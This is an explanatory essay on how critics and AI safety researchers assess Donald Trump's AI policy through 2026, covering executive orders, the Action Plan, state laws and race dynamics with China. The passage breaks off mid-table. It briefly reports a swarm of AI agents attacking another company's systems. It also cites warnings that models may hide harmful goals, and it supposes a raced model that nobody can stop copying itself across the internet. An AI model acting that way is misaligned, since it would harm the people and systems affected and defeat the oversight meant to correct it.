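# How AI safety researchers and other critics judge Donald Trump's AI policy

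## What Trump has said about AI and what his administration has done

Donald Trump began his second term on 20 January 2025 and that day revoked the executive order on AI safety that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. Trump's administration has since treated AI as a race with China, promoted data centre construction and opposed individual states' AI laws. From mid-2026 it has also arranged voluntary safety checks with the largest AI developers.

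AI safety researchers study what could go wrong with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. People might use these models to build weapons or break into computer networks, or might become unable to correct or stop them, which researchers call loss of control. Legal scholars and think tanks tend to focus on who makes decisions about AI and under what rules. The administration's supporters reply that heavy regulation would slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump himself has called AI frightening, but has then mostly governed as though speed mattered more than the danger.

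### A candidate's warnings

In February 2024 Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business asked Trump, then the front-runner for the Republican nomination, about digital currency issued by a central bank. Trump called it dangerous, then said AI might be more dangerous. The Hill's *Trump: AI ‘maybe the most dangerous thing out there’* reports that he said AI had "no real solution" and called it "so scary". His example was a fabricated video of him endorsing a product. A 2024 *Memo* by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, written before that summer's presidential debate, quotes him at greater length. In that version, Trump also says that something must happen and that "it has to be done fast".

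Trump discussed AI again in June 2024 on YouTuber Logan Paul's podcast. He agreed that it was "alarming" and said it might start a war if a fake video showed the American president announcing a nuclear launch and a rival government fired back before the missiles were due to land. According to TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024), Trump had asked Elon Musk whether the rival could tell that the video was fake, and Musk had said there was no way. Trump also said that America must "take the lead over China" and complained that environmentalists' worries about energy could hold the country back. He recalled "super geniuses" in San Francisco who had explained AI to him and given his campaign $12 million.

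That podcast seems to have been his deepest engagement with AI before the election. Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, found that Trump barely mentioned AI on the campaign trail. He told Paul that AI would come whatever anyone did, so America had to be ahead, and that "we have to be very careful with it".

### Repeal, and the race with China

The strongest part of the Biden order rested on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the government compel companies to act for national defence. Under section 4.2, which the Federal Register (2023) prints in full, the Commerce Department had to make developers of the largest models report on three matters:

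- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, along with any safety measures the company had taken.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The section required only reporting and gave the government no power to stop a model's release.

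Opinions differed on how much the repeal changed. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* that most of the order had directed agencies to write reports, which they had finished. The reporting requirement for developers was still in force, though the public knew little about how it worked in practice. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had helped shape Biden's AI policy, called the move a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement".

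Three days later Trump signed a replacement of sorts, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to find and undo anything from the Biden order that hindered this policy, and to draft an action plan within 180 days.

Trump's officials openly scorned AI safety that year. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that censorship and regulation had long been imposed under the guise of national security. *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a May 2026 Platformer column, recounts both episodes and describes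 how far the mood had since changed.

The plan Trump had asked for, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), came out in July 2025. It lists the repeal of Biden's AI order among the steps already taken against red tape, on the ground that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This was an objection more to where the order might lead than to what it had done. In December Trump signed an order against state AI laws. *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026) lists it as the announcement of a national framework to override most such laws. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A National Policy Framework for AI, with recommendations for Congress, followed in March 2026.

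Trump expressed unease about AI only once in 2025, and mildly. NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) reports that at the United Nations in September he proposed an AI system to check whether countries were complying with the ban on biological weapons. The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025) reports him saying that many people thought AI could be "one of the great things ever", but that it could also be dangerous.

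### Mythos and the order that Trump cancelled, then signed

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of organisations a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it. That month an interviewer asked Trump whether the government should have safeguards on AI, such as a "kill switch". "There should be," he answered, as Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026) reported on 15 April. Within a day, the Future of Life Institute, a safety advocacy group, tied the remark to Mythos in *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

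The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine models before release. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said on television that the administration was studying an order under which developers would release new models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". (The FDA approves medicines.) Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called this "a 180". Goldman (2026) reports both quotations in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, and adds that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Testing had evidently continued through the months of scorn, so officials' statements changed more than the testers' work did.

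The White House invited the leaders of the main AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. Hours before the ceremony, he called it off. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks had all spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had left the post of White House AI "czar" in March but still advised the president. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". The source added that Sacks hated the order too and that it was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to end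 in disaster. Semafor heard that the callers had allies inside the government, including staff of the vice president and officials of the National Economic Council, whose director had talked about FDA-style approval two weeks earlier.

On 2 June Trump signed the order after all. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) compared the signed text with the May draft and found them nearly identical. Both made the arrangement voluntary and ruled out any mandatory licence. The main difference was that the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while the signed order gave it up to 30. Sacks dropped his opposition once the period was shortened, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

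Ten days later, before anyone could have set up the voluntary process, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. This was much harsher than anything in the order.

### From "hoax" to accord

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in a 12 September essay that called for slower AI development. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks.

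Trump answered on 14 September with several social media posts. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX", and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that only China was happy about. The one guardrail AI needed, he wrote, was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that he also took credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which seems inconsistent with his other claims. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live interview that afternoon and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

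Fifteen days after the posts, Trump signed a one-page safety accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, and the text left room for later laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei called the accord "a start". Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies' "accepting responsibility".

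### Do the words and the deeds match?

Critics can use dates alone to argue that Trump's actions on AI don't match his words. As a candidate he wanted something done fast, but as president he cancelled the existing safety order within hours of taking office and took more than sixteen months to sign a fuller one of his own. He favoured government safeguards in April 2026, called off an order containing some in May, and in September presented himself as the only safeguard needed. The Atlantic also found a gap between Trump's professed concern for AI security and his deep cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country against hackers. *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*, published in The Week, quotes that article at length, including its judgment that Trump's AI policies have been "inconsistent, if not incoherent" almost since his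 return to office.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also finds the policy inconsistent, saying its "seesaw approach" has disoriented regulators and industry. Events in spring 2026 support this. Hassett promised something like drug approval for AI, but the resulting order forbade it. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models across the government because the Pentagon had labelled the company a security risk in a contract dispute, while others were trying to get agencies more access to Mythos, an Anthropic model. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who used to advise a Senate committee, attributed the cancelled signing to divisions within the administration.

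Over the whole period, though, the policy looks steadier than that, with more muddle in its execution than in its aims. Every major act of 2025 pushed in the same direction. The June order and the September accord asked companies to cooperate but required nothing of them. Trump cited the lead over China when he cancelled the signing in May, as he had to Logan Paul two years earlier and did again in his September posts. Basu concludes that Trump has been an "accelerationist", someone who wants AI built as fast as possible, from the start. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) finds a different continuity, a preference for broad presidential discretion over ordinary rules. That would help explain how the same government could disclaim any licensing power and then shut foreigners out of Anthropic's models overnight.

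The law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, observed that a few last-minute calls were enough to derail even an order so deferential to the industry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the delay and the softer text as support for the view that leading technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch. The events of 20 and 21 May make that view hard to dispute.

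Industry pressure explains less of Trump's AI policy than it first appears to. The calls won a twelve-day delay and a shorter review. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI supported the order that Musk and Zuckerberg helped to stop. September is a better test. By then Musk had joined Amodei and Altman in asking for more government oversight, but Trump dismissed all three and phoned Huang, who thought the alarm was overblown. If Trump simply followed the most powerful voices in the industry, he would have listened to the three of them that week. He seems to side with advisers who tell him what he already believes.

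Platformer offers a kinder explanation, that officials changed their minds when they saw what a model could do. (Its columnist discloses an engagement to an Anthropic employee.) The timing and Bessent's role fit this explanation. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* reports that the Treasury secretary met the banks about Mythos in April and spent the following months steering the administration away from a hands-off policy. Public anger over data centres was also growing, with midterm elections due in November, so Mythos may not be the only reason for the change.

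The conversion was also narrow, since it concerned hacking. Axios judged in its June newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) that AI safety was not the centrepiece of Trump's strategy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from safety, meaning making AI systems act in line with human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks. Only officials were converted. In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump had far more alarming evidence before him than in April, yet he called the danger a hoax.

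Trump's position may be less contradictory than his critics claim. The dangers he described in 2024 were deepfakes, such as a fake endorsement or a fake announcement of a missile launch. He didn't mention AI escaping human control in those reported remarks. A person can consistently fear deepfakes and scoff at robot takeovers. Trump also wanted to beat China from the beginning, and said so in the same podcast in which he expressed his fear. Safety advocates who quoted "so scary" as if he shared their worry were reading a lot into it.

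This defence accounts for most of the change between 2024 and September 2026, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the Biden order dealt with deepfakes, the danger Trump had described. Section 4.5 had agencies work out how to label AI-made content, detect it and prove where genuine material came from, and Trump cancelled that work on his first day. The loss was modest because agencies had already finished most of the order's reports, and Trump later signed the Take It Down Act of 2025 against intimate deepfakes.

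The other is the kill switch. The interviewer introduced the phrase in the context of banking, and three words on television are weak evidence of a policy. Still, Trump said that the government should have a kill switch, which is a device for stopping a system that people can no longer trust to stop itself. Five months later he wrote that a strong and smart president was all the control AI needed. Deepfakes do not explain the conflict between those two statements, and Trump has not publicly tried to reconcile them.

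## The case for fast development and light regulation

Trump's advisers argue for speed more carefully than Trump does. They expect AI to bring enormous benefits, think companies already have good reasons to make it safe, and suspect that rules written now would mostly help whoever is ahead. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, JD Vance said onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". A giant company can afford the lawyers and compliance staff needed for almost any rule, but the expense could put a start-up out of business.

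David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also blamed fear of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Fortune described this as a network of billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money. By January 2026 Sacks was equating calls for more safety infrastructure with abandoning the AI race, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

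Donors from that movement have paid for a good deal of AI safety research and advocacy, but they can hardly account for how widespread the worry has become. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites September polls in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among both Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters, 17% called that almost certain. The heads of AI companies were also giving warnings by then, so the polls don't show what people thought when Sacks first complained.

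Think tanks made a calmer case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), published the day after the plan came out, called it "a giant leap in the right direction". The American Enterprise Institute's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* suggests that existing law might deal with consumer harm and biased algorithms better than new rules that could hold back American companies. On this view, a lender that discriminates breaks the law whether or not it used AI.

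### What is in the AI Action Plan

Sacks signed the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser. They wrote that America must innovate "faster and more comprehensively than our competitors". Under the plan's more than 90 recommendations, federal agencies would look for rules that hinder AI and support open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They would also exempt some data centre work from environmental review, offer federal land for building and strengthen the power grid. Abroad, the government would sell allies American chips and models as a package and tighten export controls against rivals.

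Several other sections of the plan resemble proposals from AI safety organisations. According to one, "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", so even experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to start a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on controlling AI systems and on making them withstand hostile inputs. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was to work with developers to examine how frontier models might help hackers or weapons makers. The rationale was that America has the most capable models, so dangers found in them show what adversaries will soon possess.

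The plan's biosecurity section is the strictest. Any institution that receives federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer. The plan calls for enforcing this rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

Safety advocates had expected much worse. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calling the plan "cautiously promising", and Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute calling parts of it a "step in the right direction". Carson's colleague Nonnecke, in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, praised the interpretability research, the preparations for AI accidents and the proposed evaluation system, "something akin to FDA approvals". Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, listed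 federal testing of frontier models first. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had asked the White House for government capacity to evaluate models and ambitious reliability research, and the plan included versions of both.

The most detailed reading came from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could kill everyone, found the proposals "far superior to the rhetoric" and gave several reasons why people who normally disagree all liked the plan. Readers worried about AI focused on the proposed actions, while unworried readers focused on the defiant tone. The worried readers had also come to expect little from this administration. The plan was also competently drafted, and much of the credit for that goes to Dean Ball, then a White House adviser and, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the main staff drafter.

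Some of the praise reflected low expectations, since the plan left out a lot. It never mentions artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, or the danger of losing control of it. Four months earlier, the evaluation group METR had warned the White House that AI systems could plausibly develop harmful goals and hide them. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for standards on measuring whether models can act alone for long periods, automate AI research or subvert human control, and asked officials to prepare for interventions such as reporting requirements. The plan took up tests for weapons and hacking but left out the rest. Even AEI's generally friendly review raised concerns that the plan didn't address machines that might outthink their creators.

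Most of what safety advocates praised also commits the government to act but places no requirements on developers. As Transformer pointed out, an evaluation system is useful only if companies evaluate their models, and the plan doesn't require them to. This is awkward for supporters of light regulation, because the plan treats voluntary promises as insufficient for DNA orders, where the danger is a pathogen.

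After a year, the AI Action Plan had mixed results. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reports that agencies had turned several of its recommendations into working programmes. But Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, found that the White House's handling of security flaws had "veered from that policy document" and created uncertainty in markets.

### Did the Biden order hold back investment?

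Supporters of light regulation argue that safety rules cost money and take time, and that investors prefer places with fewer of them. America's AI Action Plan says, "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage."

The Biden order itself seems to have done little to smother AI development. It mainly required developers to submit reports, and a careful company would already have had most of the contents on file. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, that much training would take roughly 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. Paying a few employees to write the reports would add almost nothing to that.

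The argument is stronger when it rests on expectations, because investors care about future rules as well as present ones, and the plan itself objected to where the order might lead. Repealing the order may have reassured some investors. But the building boom was already well under way in 2024, the one full year in which the order was in force, so the repeal cannot have started it. Since then, the models have improved greatly and companies have found many more paying customers, which would have attracted investment under either president.

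The plan names the "limited and slow adoption of AI" in large organisations as the bottleneck, and says environmental permits make it almost impossible to build data centres and power plants fast enough. Deregulation could well help with both, and safety advocates often agree. Mowshowitz supported the permit reforms and wanted more, objecting that the plan neglected solar and wind power and skilled immigration. Someone can support both faster permits for power lines and stricter tests for AI models. Evidence that environmental permits delay construction is therefore little evidence that safety rules slow AI.

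Unpredictable government can put off investors too. Since June 2026 every developer has known that the US government could cut foreign users off from a new model overnight, as it did to Anthropic. A published rule would at least let companies plan.

### Fifty sets of state rules

At the plan's launch, Trump called for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states" and said "you can't have one state holding you up". The argument has some force because a developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it must either meet the strictest state's rules or leave that market. California's legislature could in effect write the rules for Texans, who did not elect it.

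Only Congress can generally impose such a standard, by passing a law that overrides state laws (preemption), and it has declined to do so. In mid-2025 Republicans tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?* (Frazier, 2025) describes a fierce battle over the proposal, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

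The AI Action Plan was milder. It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding, but said the government should not interfere with "prudent laws". Nonnecke feared that even this could punish states for protecting their residents. In December 2025 Trump went further with Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and money. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, it created a process for identifying state policies to challenge and linked that process to federal grants. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The March framework then returned the matter to Congress.

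The largest states carried on regulating AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish frameworks, but must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them $1 million. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

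Only three of the fifty states have set rules for frontier safety so far, and those rules overlap heavily. A company that reports a safety incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. New York's revenue threshold exempts the start-ups that Vance worried about. In September the biggest developers voluntarily promised Trump that they would undergo outside audits, so an audit requirement should be workable for them.

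The complaint is stronger against laws such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, which can apply to any business, including a small one, that uses AI to choose employees or tenants. Mowshowitz made a similar distinction. He wrote that using federal pressure against discrimination bills while leaving New York's RAISE Act alone "seems great", but that going after all state regulation would be worrying.

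Critics mostly object to the lack of a federal replacement for the state laws. Mowshowitz suspected that people who ask for a single federal standard often want one that lets developers do as they like. Congressional Democrats complained in July 2025 that states were acting "in the absence of any meaningful federal alternative". Trump's later agreements with developers are voluntary, so they have not supplied one. If Congress overrode the three state laws today and did nothing else, frontier developers would have few binding safety duties left in the United States. A federal law with similar duties would answer both sides' complaints, but Trump has not asked for one.

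### Rules that age quickly

Supporters also warn that lawmakers who regulate a young technology will target the wrong thing. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which wants more regulation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of these models advanced the frontier, but the Biden order's general threshold would not have covered them.

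The threshold used training computation as a stand-in for ability, on the theory that a model needs an enormous amount of it to become dangerous. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would take roughly 5 × 10^23 (10^26 ÷ 6^3) three years later, less than a two-hundredth of the threshold.

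This objection is serious when a law sets a compute threshold and never updates it, but weaker against the Biden order, which used the threshold only as a stopgap. New York avoids the problem by using revenue instead, although that could miss a small company with a dangerous model. Regulators could also test what a model can do and base its developer's duties on the results.

Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation Claude models used. Without a reporting duty, officials relying on public estimates would have believed that a 10^26 threshold was still working. A reporting duty might at least have made them wonder why a leading developer's best models never appeared in its reports. Supporters can fairly reply that federal agencies revise their rules slowly, and that three years is not long by their standards.

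### "Stop pretending you need anyone else's permission"

When Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead. He supported slowing down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but said they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He wrote that demanding their favourite regulations in return would look like blackmail, and that failing to slow down would prove they were after regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect leading companies from competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks also rejected any suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

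Vance was also suspicious of the companies' requests for regulation, which he called a "Trojan horse", as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. That week he also said that companies creating Frankenstein should not ask the government for rules: "if you're building Frankenstein, number one, you should stop." Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treats this half-sceptical stance as an act that is useful to Republicans preparing for life after Trump. Whatever his motive, Vance had a point. A company that sincerely believes its next model might cause a catastrophe shouldn't build it, even if no law forbids it.

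Some of Trump's critics are also suspicious of Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but does not want Amodei to design it, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. Yet Altman and Musk also backed the call for a slowdown, even though it would keep their companies behind, which is hard to explain if its purpose was to protect Anthropic. All three might still gain from rules that kept newcomers out, so exemptions for small developers matter a great deal.

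Critics make a similar charge against Sacks. emptywheel's *David Sacks and the Entire American Tech Stack Win!* (2025) discusses a New York Times profile in which Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, called Sacks a quintessential example of ethical conflicts. Sacks's spokesperson replied that he "wants the entire American tech stack to win". Whether a particular rule would work does not depend on either side's motives.

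The main answer to Sacks is that one company cannot slow its rivals. If Anthropic stops alone, its customers and researchers can move to a competitor, which may then build the same dangerous model a few months later. Anthropic would have lost a lot and the public would be barely safer. Each developer may be willing to slow down only if the others do too, so that none falls behind, which is why Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom".

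Sacks half conceded this when he wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, within a week of his post, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was already an illegal agreement. The companies may win, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Sacks had said that nobody needed the government's permission, but even this guidance would have to come from the government.

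Instead of an approval system, Sacks would rely on market pressure and product liability, which lets injured people sue the maker of a defective product. Constantin points out that Europe has also chosen liability and will apply strict rules to software from 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove negligence. But Europe also has its AI Act, which places duties on developers before anyone is hurt. Sacks's own record on liability is less clear, because under the plan he signed in 2025, officials were to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Those are consumer protection cases, not injury claims, but the instruction was to go easier on AI companies. The threat of lawsuits can make a company careful about harms it could afford to pay for. It works less well for a pandemic or a banking collapse, because the damages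 would exceed everything the company owns.

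## Whether racing China makes a catastrophe more likely

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, and Trump reasons the same way about countries. Hashim and colleagues report that he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" among his "hoax" posts in September 2026. On the day he signed the safety accord, he told the Associated Press and other reporters that the contest with China would have no "second place". Critics use the term "race framing" for the view that one country will win AI, so slowing down means losing. They fear that if two governments believe this, both will rush, and that rushing could do more harm than losing would.

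### The case for staying ahead

When reporters asked Trump on 10 September about human extinction from AI, he said he had no concerns. He worried about losing the race, which would put America "in a very bad position". He thought the country was about a year ahead of China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). On that estimate, a year's pause would use up the whole lead.

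In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions an argument common in Washington: the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain a permanent strategic advantage, so America should go as fast as it can and deny China chips.

The advantage might last because AI can help build better AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period in which AI gradually takes over AI research. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with the first half of the progress taking about 15 months and the second half only three. A rival three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader finished. These numbers describe a scenario and are not predictions, and several come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads. Still, anyone who expects progress to speed up like this has a reason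 to protect even a small lead.

It is less clear what the winner would do next. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what good it is to reach AGI first "and then stand by while they catch up". Lasting power would require America to stop China from reaching AGI too, perhaps by force, which Trump's slogans don't mention. A Chinese leader who took the argument seriously would also have a motive to attack American data centres before the race ended.

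### How a race could end in disaster

Imagine an American developer with a new model that needs three more months of testing. The developer thinks a Chinese competitor is close behind, so it tests for one month and releases the model. The competitor sees this and shortens its own tests. The American developer now expects to have even less time to test its next model, and cuts testing again. Neither company wants a dangerous system, but eventually one of them releases a model that nobody can correct or stop. If that model can copy itself across the internet, it harms both countries, whichever one built it.

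*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race could also leave less time and money for AI safety research, and that secrecy would make public debate harder. Officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that "race dynamics" were already "driving unsafe decision-making" at the leading companies. He wanted regulation and legal liability to change that. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, called Trump's stance "terrible policy" and accused him of "doing exactly nothing".

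*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for this account. It found that players who fell behind developed AI less safely, which suggests that pushing China further behind could make Chinese developers less careful. But it is weak evidence about two governments facing a shared catastrophe, because the game was short and simple, players who took risks endangered only themselves, and the main findings came from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

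Competition makes caution harder, but AI companies have not abandoned it altogether. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, told Context in early 2025 that he worried Trump's push against regulation would encourage American developers to stop writing safety frameworks. The largest developers still have them, though California law now requires this. In September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

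### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, because precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

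A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but if *e* is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is roughly what "no second place" implies.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or any other team is. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. With *n* teams, it would have won anyway in one case in *n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of catastrophe. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the teams settle at that level of safety, or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1.

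With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the formula gives a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case lowers the chance to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between rivals and merging projects.

They also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. In this example, that knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a developer can build up a lead before its rival notices. The difference probably comes from timing. Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's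 developers can keep watching each other and speed up if a rival does. Countries can do that too, so the later model seems the better guide to whether America and China should share information.

Another important limitation of the older model is that, at full enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing. Most people would consider human extinction a good deal worse than a Chinese victory.

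### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if a careful developer wins and 10% if a fast one does. If both are careful or both are fast, each has an equal chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 90% of the time. Assume at first that a catastrophe would take away the prize but do the developers no other harm.

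| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 49 each |
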